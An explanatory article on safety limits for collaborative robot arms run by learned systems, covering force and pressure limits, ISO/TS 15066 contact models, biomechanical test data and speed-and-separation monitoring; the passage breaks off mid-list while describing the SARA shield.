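# Safety limits that hold even when a learned system misperceives the world

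## What a safety limit has to know about the world

A safety limit is a restriction that designers place on a machine or program so that its mistakes cause little harm. Some limits work only while the system perceives its surroundings correctly, and others work even when it does not. The difference matters most for learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody can list in advance all the ways such a system may misread a scene, so it helps to know which limits still work when it does.

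Suppose a robot arm packs boxes at a table where a person also works, and a learned system controls the arm using camera images. The worker reaches for a roll of tape, the system classifies the hand as a small box, and the arm moves to grasp it. Whether the worker is injured now depends on factors unrelated to the classification, such as how hard the gripper can squeeze and how fast the arm can move.

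Something similar happened in South Korea in November 2023, when an industrial robot at a produce distribution centre killed a robotics company worker who was inspecting its sensors. The robot was lifting boxes of bell peppers onto a pallet when its arm pushed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. Police said the robot had apparently identified him as a box (The Korea Times, 2023). The account gives no sign that the robot used a learned system, and a machine can make this mistake without one.

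In robotics, a policy is the part of a system that turns what it senses into its next action. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines it as a mapping from a human intent (here, packing the boxes) and the current observation to a robot action. In that paper, a world model predicts how the scene will change if the robot takes a given action, and it can control the robot only when coupled to a planner or a policy. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that usage varies. A looser sense is more useful for safety, because a policy with no explicit predictor still acts as if certain things were true. An arm that closes its gripper on a hand behaves as if the hand were a box and squeezing it were harmless. So "world model" will mean a system's internal picture of its surroundings and of what its actions will do, whether engineers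 built that picture in or can only infer it from behaviour. A misperception is a difference between the real state of the world and the state the system acts on.

### Why a good average does not bound a single error

Better perception helps, but a measured success rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 completes 96.75% of the standard tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. On 10,030 altered versions of those tasks, with no further training, success falls to 80.03%. It is still 94.92% under new lighting but only 65.67% with a different camera viewpoint. The alterations differ in difficulty, so these numbers do not isolate a cause. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which alters the robot's hardware setup, finds a similar spread, with mean success at the third level of severity ranging from 0.448 to 0.931 depending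 on what changes. A failed task usually means something like a dropped bowl rather than an injury, so these results do not measure accident rates.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows that the probability of failure of a yes-or-no classifier equals its error rate over the conditions of use. In practice, engineers estimate that rate from test data, and the estimate holds only if the data are representative. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image datasets rarely are. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the pictures a camera might take, and a larger collection gathered in the same way has the same gaps. Their claim may be too sweeping in general, since they allow that a year of X-rays from one hospital may serve as a random sample for that hospital, but it seems right for a workshop where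 people reach into the scene in ways nobody planned.

Image classifiers also make errors far more often than a robot's safety controls are allowed to fail dangerously. Goldman and Tsotsos put the error of the best classifiers at around 1%, on a test that allows five guesses per image. A camera that delivers ten images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 wrong classifications an hour. The usual target for a robot's safety controls is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is crude, since most wrong classifications are harmless and a system can smooth over isolated ones.

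Average accuracy can also be high even when a model misses most dangerous cases, because those cases are rare. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested whether models that read images and text can recognise when a robot is in a failure state. One of them, RoboBrain2.5, classified every harmless state correctly but caught only 1.6% of the failures. If one state in a hundred were a failure, it would still be right 99% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more balanced. It classified 91.2% of harmless states correctly but still caught only 52.8% of the failures.

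Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, state that a model with a low mean error is unsafe if its losses have a heavy upper tail. They use conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. Suppose that 999 grasps out of 1,000 cause no loss and one breaks a hand, a loss of 1,000. The mean loss is then only 1, while the conditional value-at-risk for the worst 0.1% of grasps is 1,000.

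Training a system to keep that tail average low is worthwhile, and in experiments the method of Löhr and colleagues avoided catastrophic decisions while giving up little average performance. But calculating the tail average requires the true probabilities of the outcomes, and the learner has only estimates, which are least reliable in the tail. Löhr and colleagues respond by planning for the worst of the probability distributions that are plausible given the data. This makes a bad grasp less likely but leaves the gripper as strong as before. Expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it does. Besides improving perception to lower the probability, designers can cap the gripper's force, which lowers the harm whatever the probability turns out to be.

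### Four kinds of information

Safety limits differ in what they need to be told about the world, and the packing arm could have any of the following.

Some limits need no information about the world. If the arm's motors are too weak to break a finger, they can't break one, whatever the camera shows, and soft padding spreads the contact over more skin. Software can be limited in the same way by withholding permissions, since a program without access to a bank account cannot empty it. In an earlier edition of its general machinery standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2003) put such measures first because they are likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards may fail or people may defeat them. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, keeps the same order. The drawback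 is that the arm stays weak even when nobody is near and it has a heavy box to lift.

Own-state limits use only measurements of the machine itself, such as joint speed, motor torque or money already spent. Hauke and colleagues list standard functions for electric drives that keep speed or torque below a set value. Robot standards also set a "reduced speed" of at most 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. These limits are the same for a hand as for a box, so the arm still closes on the hand, but slowly and with limited force. The standards on collaborative robots cover how much force each part of the body tolerates.

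Separate-sensor limits get information about the surroundings from a device that is outside the learned system and built to a stated reliability. A typical example is a laser scanner that stops the arm when anything comes too close. This can work without any understanding of the scene. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) explains that choosing which object to approach may take vision and language, but distance or position measurements are enough to decide whether moving forward risks a collision. The scanner would stop the packing arm before it touched the hand if its beam covered the height at which the hand comes in. A scanner that covers only the floor, to detect legs, would miss the hand. Boxes also set off the scanner, so designers sometimes add what Hauke and colleagues call muting, which temporarily deactivates the safeguard while material passes through. During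 muting, the scanner won't stop the arm if a hand comes in along with a box.

Own-perception limits use the learned system's picture of the scene, so they can fail when that picture is wrong. An example is a rule that the arm must never grasp a hand. Even if the rule is written and executed correctly, it does nothing here, because the system has registered the hand as a box. Adding another learned model to check the same images is a partial improvement at best. The failure-detection scores of RoboBrain2.5 and GPT-5.5 come from tests of roughly that role. Learned perception also lacks the stated reliability that makes a scanner usable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that two networks for detecting objects and road lanes come with no error specification, and that learned estimates of distance and lane position can get worse in rain and fog. The advantage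 of own-perception limits is that the arm can work at full speed and strength until the system recognises a hand.

### Independence comes in degrees

A speed cap depends on the sensors in the arm's joints, though not on the camera. If a joint sensor reads low, the arm moves faster than the cap allows. The controller also needs the tool's length to calculate how fast the tip is moving, and the load's weight to tell contact from gravity. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has clauses on both settings. If somebody fits a longer gripper and forgets to update the length setting, the controller calculates the tip's speed from the wrong length.

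Numerical caps also depend on assumptions about whom they protect. The ISO standard covers workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults, so a force that meets it may be too much for a child. Likewise, a thousand-dollar spending cap protects a company better than it protects a student.

Safety limits also depend on assumptions about the type of harm. A light curtain stops a machine when something breaks its beam, but Hauke and colleagues note that it does not protect against flying debris, which requires a solid guard. Similarly, a robot arm too weak to break a finger can still cut one if it is holding a blade. This fits ISO's position that a whole application, including the task and the tool, can be validated as collaborative, but a robot on its own cannot.

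Almost every safety limit depends on some information being right. A limit on the packing arm may fail if it depends on the same information that the misperception has corrupted.

### Terms from machine safety

Engineers have a vocabulary for how far anyone may rely on a limit. A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk, in the ISO definition that the component maker IDEC quotes. It takes in the whole chain from sensor through logic to motor or brake. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers of the main standard in this field, lists what a designer has to specify for each one, including the triggering event, the reaction, the resulting safe state and the permitted response time. (At 250 millimetres per second, an arm covers 25 millimetres in a tenth of a second.)

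The performance level of a safety function, from a to e, expresses how rarely it fails dangerously. Level d means between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. The category describes the system structure used to achieve that rate. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the function, but several undetected faults together can.

The 2011 robot standards required level d with category 3 in all cases, and Hyundai Robotics' *Safety performance* gives that rating for its collaborative robot. The 2025 edition mostly drops this uniform requirement. IBF Solutions lists defaults of d for the protective stop and reduced speed, and c for the emergency stop. Designers may depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment. For very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, the requirement is usually only b, which makes sense because safety depends less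 on the electronics when the arm can do little harm.

A performance level measures whether a function does what its designer specified, not whether the specification was sensible. A level d speed cap will reliably hold the arm to its set speed even if that speed was badly chosen. DGUV notes that the main standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so the standard offers little help to a designer who wants to use learned perception inside a safety function.

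A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, this normally means standing still, but an arm that stops while pressing a hand against the table is still hurting someone. Hauke and colleagues therefore include the escape and rescue of trapped people among the standard safety functions.

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system as it runs. When it steps in, a simpler action or controller, called the fallback, takes over. For the packing arm, the fallback would usually be to stop. A fallback is useful only if it can bring the system to a safe state in time.

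A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats both a system and the safeguard meant to catch its errors, or both halves of a duplicated safeguard. Hauke and colleagues give contamination, overheating and short circuits as examples. They estimate that duplication loses almost all its benefit once the rate of shared failures reaches 10% of one channel's dangerous failure rate, while 2% is tolerable. Roughly, two independent channels that are each out of action for one hour in a thousand are out together for one hour in a million. If a tenth of each channel's outages hit both at once, they are out together for about one hour in ten thousand. For learned systems, the shared fault may lie in the data. Glare that makes one camera image unreadable can spoil a second one, and two networks trained on the same pictures may both have seen too few gloved hands.

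### Five questions to ask of any limit

The answers below are for a torque cap on the packing arm.

- What does it cap? The torque at each joint, and through it the force of the arm on whatever it touches.
- What information does it rely on? Working joint sensors, correct settings for tool and load, and an assumption that the hand belongs to an adult. It does not use the camera.
- What harm does it bound? Bruising and crushing, but not cuts from a sharp tool.
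- What does it cost in usefulness? The arm cannot lift the heaviest boxes, even when it is alone.
- How does it fail? A sensor drifts, someone enters the wrong load, or the arm stops with the hand still trapped beneath it.

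## Collaborative robot arms: caps on force and pressure

A torque cap like the one on the packing arm is part of a method called power and force limiting. The robot may touch people, as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for the part of the body the robot hits. Industrial standards recognise three other methods, one of which stops the robot before it touches anyone. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that power and force limiting is the only one of the four that accounts for physical contact.

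The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, listed the four methods without explaining how to carry them out. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016), a technical specification, provided the details. It contains a table of limits for the whole body and a note that ISO expects the values to change.

In 2025 most of the specification moved into the new edition of the main standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts clause by clause. Power and force limiting is now clause 5.14.6, the table of limits is Annex M, and the method for measuring contacts is Annex N. A new clause, 6.3.3, requires the integrator (the company that sets up the robot for a particular job) to measure contact forces and pressures. Both annexes are formally only guidance,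 so the limits are not strictly binding, but Hartmann and colleagues think they are essential in practice because the main text refers to them.

The force and pressure limits did not change in 2025, but a revision is under way. Work on a successor called ISO 15066-1 began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. It covers biomechanical thresholds and data for contact with "robots or moving machine parts".

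### Where the limits come from

Each region of the body has a pressure limit and a force limit. The pressure limit is needed because edges and corners concentrate a modest force on a small patch of skin. Force is limited too because a broad or padded surface can overload deeper tissue or knock a person over without much pressure at any one point. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet with the same table of limits, a contact fails if it exceeds either limit.

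The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and slowly raised the load until the pressure became painful. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. Calling the values pain thresholds makes this easy to miss.

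Unlike the pressure limits, which are based on pain, the force limits are based on injury. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications and set the force limits at the onset of injuries milder than grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which denotes a minor injury. For brief contacts, in which the body part can move away, both kinds of limit double, except on the head and face. The factor of two comes from two older publications, and DGUV considers it conservative because the literature usually gives a larger one.

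ISO had few experiments to draw on in 2016, and most of the limits were provisional. The Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg ran three studies between 2015 and 2019 to replace them. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the design. About 110 volunteers took part. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the body, and the volunteer used a switch to release the rod at the first slight pain. To imitate impacts, a pendulum struck the same point repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop" or the pendulum reached its top speed of 1.25 m/s. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers used an aluminium block with slightly rounded edges for the pressure limits and a foam pad 30 mm across for the force limits. They left out the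 neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

The group then proposed new limits, again using the third quartile and assuming a workforce that is 70% male. The table lists their force limits beside the current ones. Ranges cover several points within a region.

| Body region | Clamped, current (N) | Clamped, Fraunhofer (N) | Brief contact, current (N) | Brief contact, Fraunhofer (N) |
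| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 120–160 | 280 | 250–390 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 80–100 | 320 | 140–180 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–80 | 280 | 110 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 60–110 | 420 | 100–180 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 60–110 | 130 | 90–150 |
| Face | 65 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

The current limits for the hand fit the volunteers' pain data well, but those for the trunk are mostly about two to four times what the data suggest. That is roughly what one would expect if the current force limits mark the onset of injury. The factor of two for brief contacts now looks less conservative, because the ratio between impact and clamping limits in the foam-pad tests ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees have the results and will take them into account in the next revision.

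### From a force limit to a speed limit

Engineers cannot measure the force of a collision before it happens, so they convert each force limit into a maximum speed for the arm. The contact model in ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the soft tissue.

Suppose that a robot of mass mᵣ, moving at speed v, hits a body part of mass mₕ that is at rest. The spring compresses until the two masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is mᵣv/(mᵣ + mₕ). At that moment the compression is at its greatest, and so is the force. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought in, and the difference is

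E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ.

The spring holds this energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores E = F²/2k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk).

Some earlier derivations assumed that the collision is completely inelastic, meaning that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the peak comes before any rebound and is not affected by it.

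The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as mᵣ = M/2 + payload, where M is the total mass of the moving parts. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, mᵣ is 12 kg. For a hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a brief-contact limit of 280 N. The reduced mass μ of the arm and hand is then 0.57 kg, and the permitted speed is 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s.

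At that speed the arm carries about 11 joules of kinetic energy, but only 0.52 joules go into compressing the hand, because the arm pushes the light hand out of the way before the tissue has absorbed much. For the same reason, the weight of the arm hardly matters here. Raising the load from 2 kg to 12 kg lowers the permitted speed only from 1.35 to 1.34 m/s.

### When the hand cannot move away

A hand lying against the table can't move out of the way, so the model treats its mass as infinite and μ equals the robot's full 12 kg. The permitted speed drops to about 0.30 m/s. An arm moving at 1.35 m/s because its designers expected the hand to recoil would hit a trapped hand with about 1,280 N, more than four times the limit. Load also matters when the hand is trapped, and raising the load to 12 kg lowers the permitted speed to 0.22 m/s.

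The cap works without a camera, but it depends on a correct assumption about whether the robot could trap a body part. An engineer makes this assumption once, by looking at the workplace, and it can become false if somebody later moves a shelf next to the robot.

Zanella and colleagues criticise how the specification handles clamping. On their reading, it uses the lower force limit, 140 N for the hand, but leaves the masses in the model unchanged. That would permit 0.68 m/s in the example. But if the hand cannot recoil, the same model predicts a first peak of about 640 N at that speed. They recommend using the infinite-mass formula with the lower limit wherever clamping is possible, which reduces the permitted speed to 0.15 m/s. The specification does adjust the mass in one case, setting it to a full body weight of 75 kg for thighs, knees and lower legs, because a standing person cannot pull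 a leg away.

A robot limited to 0.15 m/s is much less productive than one allowed to move at 1.35 m/s, which is a reason to let the robot choose its own limit. Zanella and colleagues describe an ideal system that perceives which body part is at risk and whether anything could trap it, then adjusts its speed to suit. They add that most factories do not have such a system, partly because the technology is not reliable enough. The cap would then depend on the robot's own perception. If the robot mistook a cluttered table for a clear one, it would raise its speed limit where it could trap a hand.

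### What enforces the cap

DGUV lists four safety functions that these arms usually need. One is a mode selector with an enabling switch, which operators use for tasks such as changing the safety limits. The other three can work from the arm's own sensors. Torque or force monitoring limits how hard the arm can keep pushing after contact. Speed monitoring limits the force of the initial impact. Position monitoring keeps the arm out of positions where it could reach a person's head or neck. Rounded edges and padding also help, and they need no electronics. Where pressure is the deciding limit, Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed.

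The speed limit is necessary even though almost all of these arms can detect a collision and back away, because the first peak in force comes too quickly. In the model, the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) after first touch, which for the hand in the example is about 4 milliseconds if it can recoil and 20 milliseconds if it is clamped. Within that time the arm would have to detect a torque clearly greater than friction or noise, send a stop command through its safety controller, and lose most of its momentum. If it took 50 milliseconds to start braking, the peak would be over in both cases. DGUV therefore advises that force monitoring normally needs to be combined with speed monitoring, to allow for the system's reaction time.

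Detection is still useful after the first peak. If an arm traps a hand and its motors keep driving, the force continues until something stops it. If the arm detects the contact and retreats within a fraction of a second, the hand receives a short blow instead of a lasting squeeze.

To check these limits, a tester lets the robot strike a measuring device containing a spring about as stiff as the body part, 75 N/mm for a hand and 10 N/mm for an abdomen. According to DGUV (2022), the stiffness of real body parts sometimes differs from that of the springs, and testers then have to convert the readings.

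Under DGUV's 2017 sheet, a limit on speed or force counts in these tests only if it is a safety function. The tester must switch off any other limit or assume the worst case. Even if a learned policy has moved gently in every trial, the measured force must be acceptable at the highest speed that the safety functions allow.

DGUV lets testers measure only a few selected contacts if the integrator has planned the robot's path carefully. A learned policy often has no fixed path, so the worst contact may not be among those selected. DGUV also calls for new measurements after the program changes, and it isn't obvious whether retraining a policy counts as such a change. It is probably safest to measure at the worst positions within the monitored space, whatever the policy tends to do there.

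### Four arms on the test bench

In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) tested how well the contact model predicts real forces. They started from a contradiction in how the specification classifies contact. Its opening definitions depend on whether the robot can clamp the body part or leaves it free to recoil, but later the same terms also depend on how long the contact lasts. A short blow to a trapped hand, from an arm that then backs away, fits neither definition properly.

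Kirschner and colleagues worked through five ways to read the rules for such a blow:

- Reading A treats it as a brief contact and gives the hand its normal mass of 0.6 kg.
- Reading B1 also treats it as brief but gives the hand infinite mass.
- Reading B2 is the same as B1, except that it calculates the robot's mass from a full model of the arm's dynamics.
- Reading C treats it as clamping. The integrator measures the force and compares it with the lower limit.
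- Reading D also relies on measurement but applies the higher limit for brief contacts.

For contact with a hand, reading A allows the four commercial arms in the study to move at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the arms at those speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the limit of their measuring device. Under reading B1, all the forces should have been 280 N or less. The table lists the forces they measured at two positions, one nearer the robot's base and one 100 to 200 mm further out.

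| Arm | Estimated mᵣ (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force, nearer position (N) | Force, further position (N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Robots UR10e | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

At the nearer position every arm exceeded the limit, and the Techman arm exceeded it by more than half. The speeds in the table are also about 8% lower than the formula allows, so the model did slightly worse than these numbers suggest. The Techman result is odd for another reason. Kirschner and colleagues had no figure for its moving parts and used the weight of the whole robot, which should have made the prediction too high. (Sami Haddadin, one of the authors, disclosed a shareholding in Franka Emika, whose arm came closest to the limit.)

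The results are also relevant to a dispute about the M/2 rule. The rule gives an arm the same mass in every posture, but the mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and direction of motion. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious, reducing productivity, and in some postures not cautious enough. The usual alternative is to calculate the effective mass for each posture and direction from a dynamic model of the arm, as in reading B2.

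Kirschner and colleagues could try this only on the Franka arm, where the more careful estimate of the mass gave a worse prediction of the force. The calculated mass was 2.9 kg instead of 5.54 kg, so the test speed rose from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s, and the measured forces rose to 413 N and 347 N. The M/2 rule may have happened to compensate for something else that the model leaves out, such as what the motors do during the impact, but one arm is too little evidence to tell.

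For a person's back, where the limit is 420 N, Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the model mostly overestimates the force and slows robots down unnecessarily. This conclusion is less well supported, because the speeds they list for the clamped back are less than half of what the formula allows. At those speeds the formula predicts about 175 N for each of the four arms, but they measured between 147 and 311 N. Unless the listed speeds are misprints, the model underestimated some of the forces here as well.

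They recommend replacing the formula for clamped contacts with maps of measured forces for each type of robot, so that an integrator can look up a sensible starting speed. Finding a safe speed from scratch took them about 0.87 hours for one position and one body part, which comes to more than five hours for three positions and two body parts. The measurements have to be repeated whenever somebody changes the robot's workplace. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurement requirement to raise engineering costs even for simple installations. They also expect that a method that keeps people and robots apart will often be better for jobs that need higher speeds.

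### Edges, heads and heavy loads

A force limit for blunt contact gives little protection against a sharp tool. Behrens and Pliske describe the permitted force as a curve that depends on contact area. For small areas it equals the pressure limit times the area, and it levels off at the force limit once the area is large enough. The pressure limit for the back of the hand is about 200 N/cm². An edge 1 mm wide and 1 cm long has an area of 0.1 cm², so it may press with only about 20 N, a seventh of the 140 N that the force limit allows.

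In the Mainz study, the small probe caused pain on the abdomen at about 36 N, well below the 110 N force limit there. The probe had rounded edges, so the pressure limits may not apply to a blade either. Kirschner and colleagues expect a sharp edge that keeps pressing on a trapped body part to cut or puncture it, and they note that the specification rules out sharp contact in all cases. A learned policy that picks up a knife therefore takes the arm outside the conditions its force limits were set for, even though every safety function is still working.

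Unlike other limits, those for the head do not double for brief contacts, and the limit for the face is only 65 N. The 12 kg arm from the example would have to move at less than 0.07 m/s to stay within that limit if the face could not recoil. DGUV therefore wants the workplace layout to exclude contact with the head, even when people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. Where that isn't fully possible, the integrator must keep such contacts to a minimum and measure them. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed, and if other measures leave a risk of it, a guard must keep people out. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard adds a specific duty to assess the risk of contact with the head and face.

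Excluding contact with the head relies on position monitoring, which requires another assumption about people. The robot can measure where its arm is, but an engineer has to guess where heads will be. DGUV's list of foreseeable situations includes workers who lean over to watch the process or pick up a fallen part.

Heavy workpieces are a problem because their inertia adds to the arm's. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of work because they normally cause force and pressure to exceed the limits. The packing arm could share a table with a person while handling rolls of tape, but probably not while handling crates.

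### Pain or injury

Engineers disagree about whether the limits should be set at the onset of pain or the onset of injury. On its web page, DGUV allows either, depending on the risk in the job, and describes the onset of injury as swelling or a minor bruise.

The main reason to base limits on pain is that researchers can measure it. Volunteers can say when something starts to hurt, but there are hardly any reliable data on mild injuries. Zanella and colleagues explain that most injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, none of which show when living tissue starts to be slightly damaged. Since pain begins before injury, a limit based on pain should also prevent injury. The Fraunhofer tests are consistent with this, as no volunteer suffered even a slight injury.

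Kirschner and colleagues object that pain does not measure how badly a contact could injure someone, which a risk assessment has to estimate. Pain limits also make robots slow. Early experiments suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that causes pain. Since force in the model is proportional to speed, a limit based on injury might let a robot move about three times as fast.

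The same factor gives a rough check on the current force limits. For a brief blow to the chest, three times the Fraunhofer pain limit is 330 N, somewhat above the table's limit of 280 N. For the shoulder joint, it is 300 N, below the table's limit of 420 N. If the factor holds for the shoulder joint, an arm could comply with the current limit and still leave a bruise.

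## Robot arms that slow down or stop when people come near

An arm that relies on force and pressure limits has to move slowly even when nobody is near it. Speed and separation monitoring avoids this by measuring the distance to people and slowing or stopping the robot before they can touch it. The arm can work at full speed when the area is clear, but the method protects people only if a sensor detects them.

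The sensor is often a laser scanner near the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with an inner protective field and a warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed while the warning field is clear, slows steadily as a person approaches through it, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the two fields end 1 m and 2 m from the robot, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 m away.

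### How far away the robot has to start braking

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person arrives. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for this distance. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard moved the formula into a binding annex, unlike the force and pressure limits. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set it out as a sum of six terms:

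S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ

- Sₕ is how far the person travels between detection and the moment the robot stands still. Unless something measures the person's speed, designers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.
- Sᵣ is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Sₛ is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can get into the field before the sensor detects it.
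- Zₚ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zᵣ is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person walks 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before it brakes and, if it slows evenly, another 0.15 m while braking. These distances add up to 0.89 m. The robot's position uncertainty is negligible, typically 0.1 mm according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*. Adding about 10 cm for intrusion and for error in the person's position brings the total to about 1 m.

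Svarny and colleagues also assume that the robot moves at half its speed while braking, which they acknowledge slightly relaxes the specification's very conservative requirements. If they assumed full speed until the robot stopped, the first three terms alone would add up to 1.04 m.

Most of the distance is due to the person's movement, so even short delays add a lot to it. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would add 0.26 m. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it can then stop sooner. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking strength, the first three terms together shrink to about 0.31 m.

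The intrusion distance can be much larger than in this example. A scanner near the floor detects legs, but a person can lean forward and reach well ahead of them, so C may have to cover most of an arm's length.

The assumed walking speed can also be too low. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2 m/s for arms and hands at short distances, and BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) notes that the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone who ran towards the example robot at 3 m/s from 1 m away would meet the arm after about a quarter of a second, while it was still moving at almost half its full speed.

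### When the sensor misses someone

If the sensor misses a person completely, the distance calculation gives no protection and the arm keeps moving at full speed. In the contact model for power and force limiting, an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg moving at 1 m/s would hit a trapped hand with about 950 N, more than three times the limit for a brief contact. It would hit a hand that is free to recoil with about 210 N, which is within the limit.

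A working sensor can miss a person who arrives by a route it does not cover. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, searched for such routes with a simulated person that learned to provoke dangerous collisions, for example by reaching through an opening meant for feeding in parts. They planted one flaw in each of six simulated workplaces and ran the search ten times on each. The search missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, while random movements missed it in seven. Because the flaws were planted, the experiment does not show how common such gaps are in real factories.

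Standards for safety-rated sensors, such as light curtains and laser scanners, specify what a device must detect and under what conditions. A safety scanner sends out near-infrared light and calculates an object's position from the reflection. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the international standard for these scanners, covers devices whose smallest detectable object is between 30 and 200 mm across. It includes tests for interference from other light and the background, but excludes outdoor use and complex classification of the detected object. A scanner therefore responds to a hand and a box of the same size in much the same way.

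DGUV's *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015) matches types 2, 3 and 4 of electro-sensitive protective equipment (ESPE) to performance levels c, d and e. The type also covers optical performance and the effects of the environment, because reliable electronics are of little use if bright light blinds the receiver. Some manufacturers had rated their devices on hardware reliability alone.

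A learned detector has no fixed minimum object size, and whether it finds a person depends on how that person looks to the camera. Svarny and colleagues used OpenPose, a program that locates joints and facial features in images. They discarded detections with a confidence below 0.6 because these were often false positives, and they chose that threshold by running the program on a scene with nobody in it. A test on an empty scene can't measure how often the program misses people, and a higher threshold can only make misses more frequent. They also warn that an object blocking the camera's view could make the distance estimate wrong.

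Learned detectors are attractive because they can distinguish a person from a box and a head from a hand. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) slowed an arm according to which body part was closest and shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. But image processing takes time, and the distance formula has to include that delay. They measured it by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Each measurement lasted 300 seconds, so rarer and longer delays may exist. Bricher and Müller describe their framework as a feasibility study and say it is not a certified safety system.

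A separate document, BSI's *Safety of machinery*, covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects. It notes that in public places these sensors may also have to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks.

### The SARA shield

A protective field stops the robot whether a person is reaching for the gripper or standing still near the base. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more selective method, the SARA shield, developed at the Technical University of Munich. It tracks each part of the body separately and allows contact if the arm is moving gently enough. The shield checks the motions that the robot's controller commands, and the controller can be a learned policy.

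The shield uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach within a given time. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the shield uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. It models a person's forearm, for example, as a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) around the forearm's measured position. The shield enlarges the capsule to allow for measurement error and delay, then expands it in every direction at 1.6 m/s, which adds 0.48 m in 0.3 seconds. The robot's own set stays small because the shield has the robot's planned path and the robot follows it closely.

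In each control cycle, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the next short step that the controller wants and adds a braking motion that would stop the arm along the same path.
2. It calculates the space that each part of the robot and each part of the body could occupy during the combined motion.
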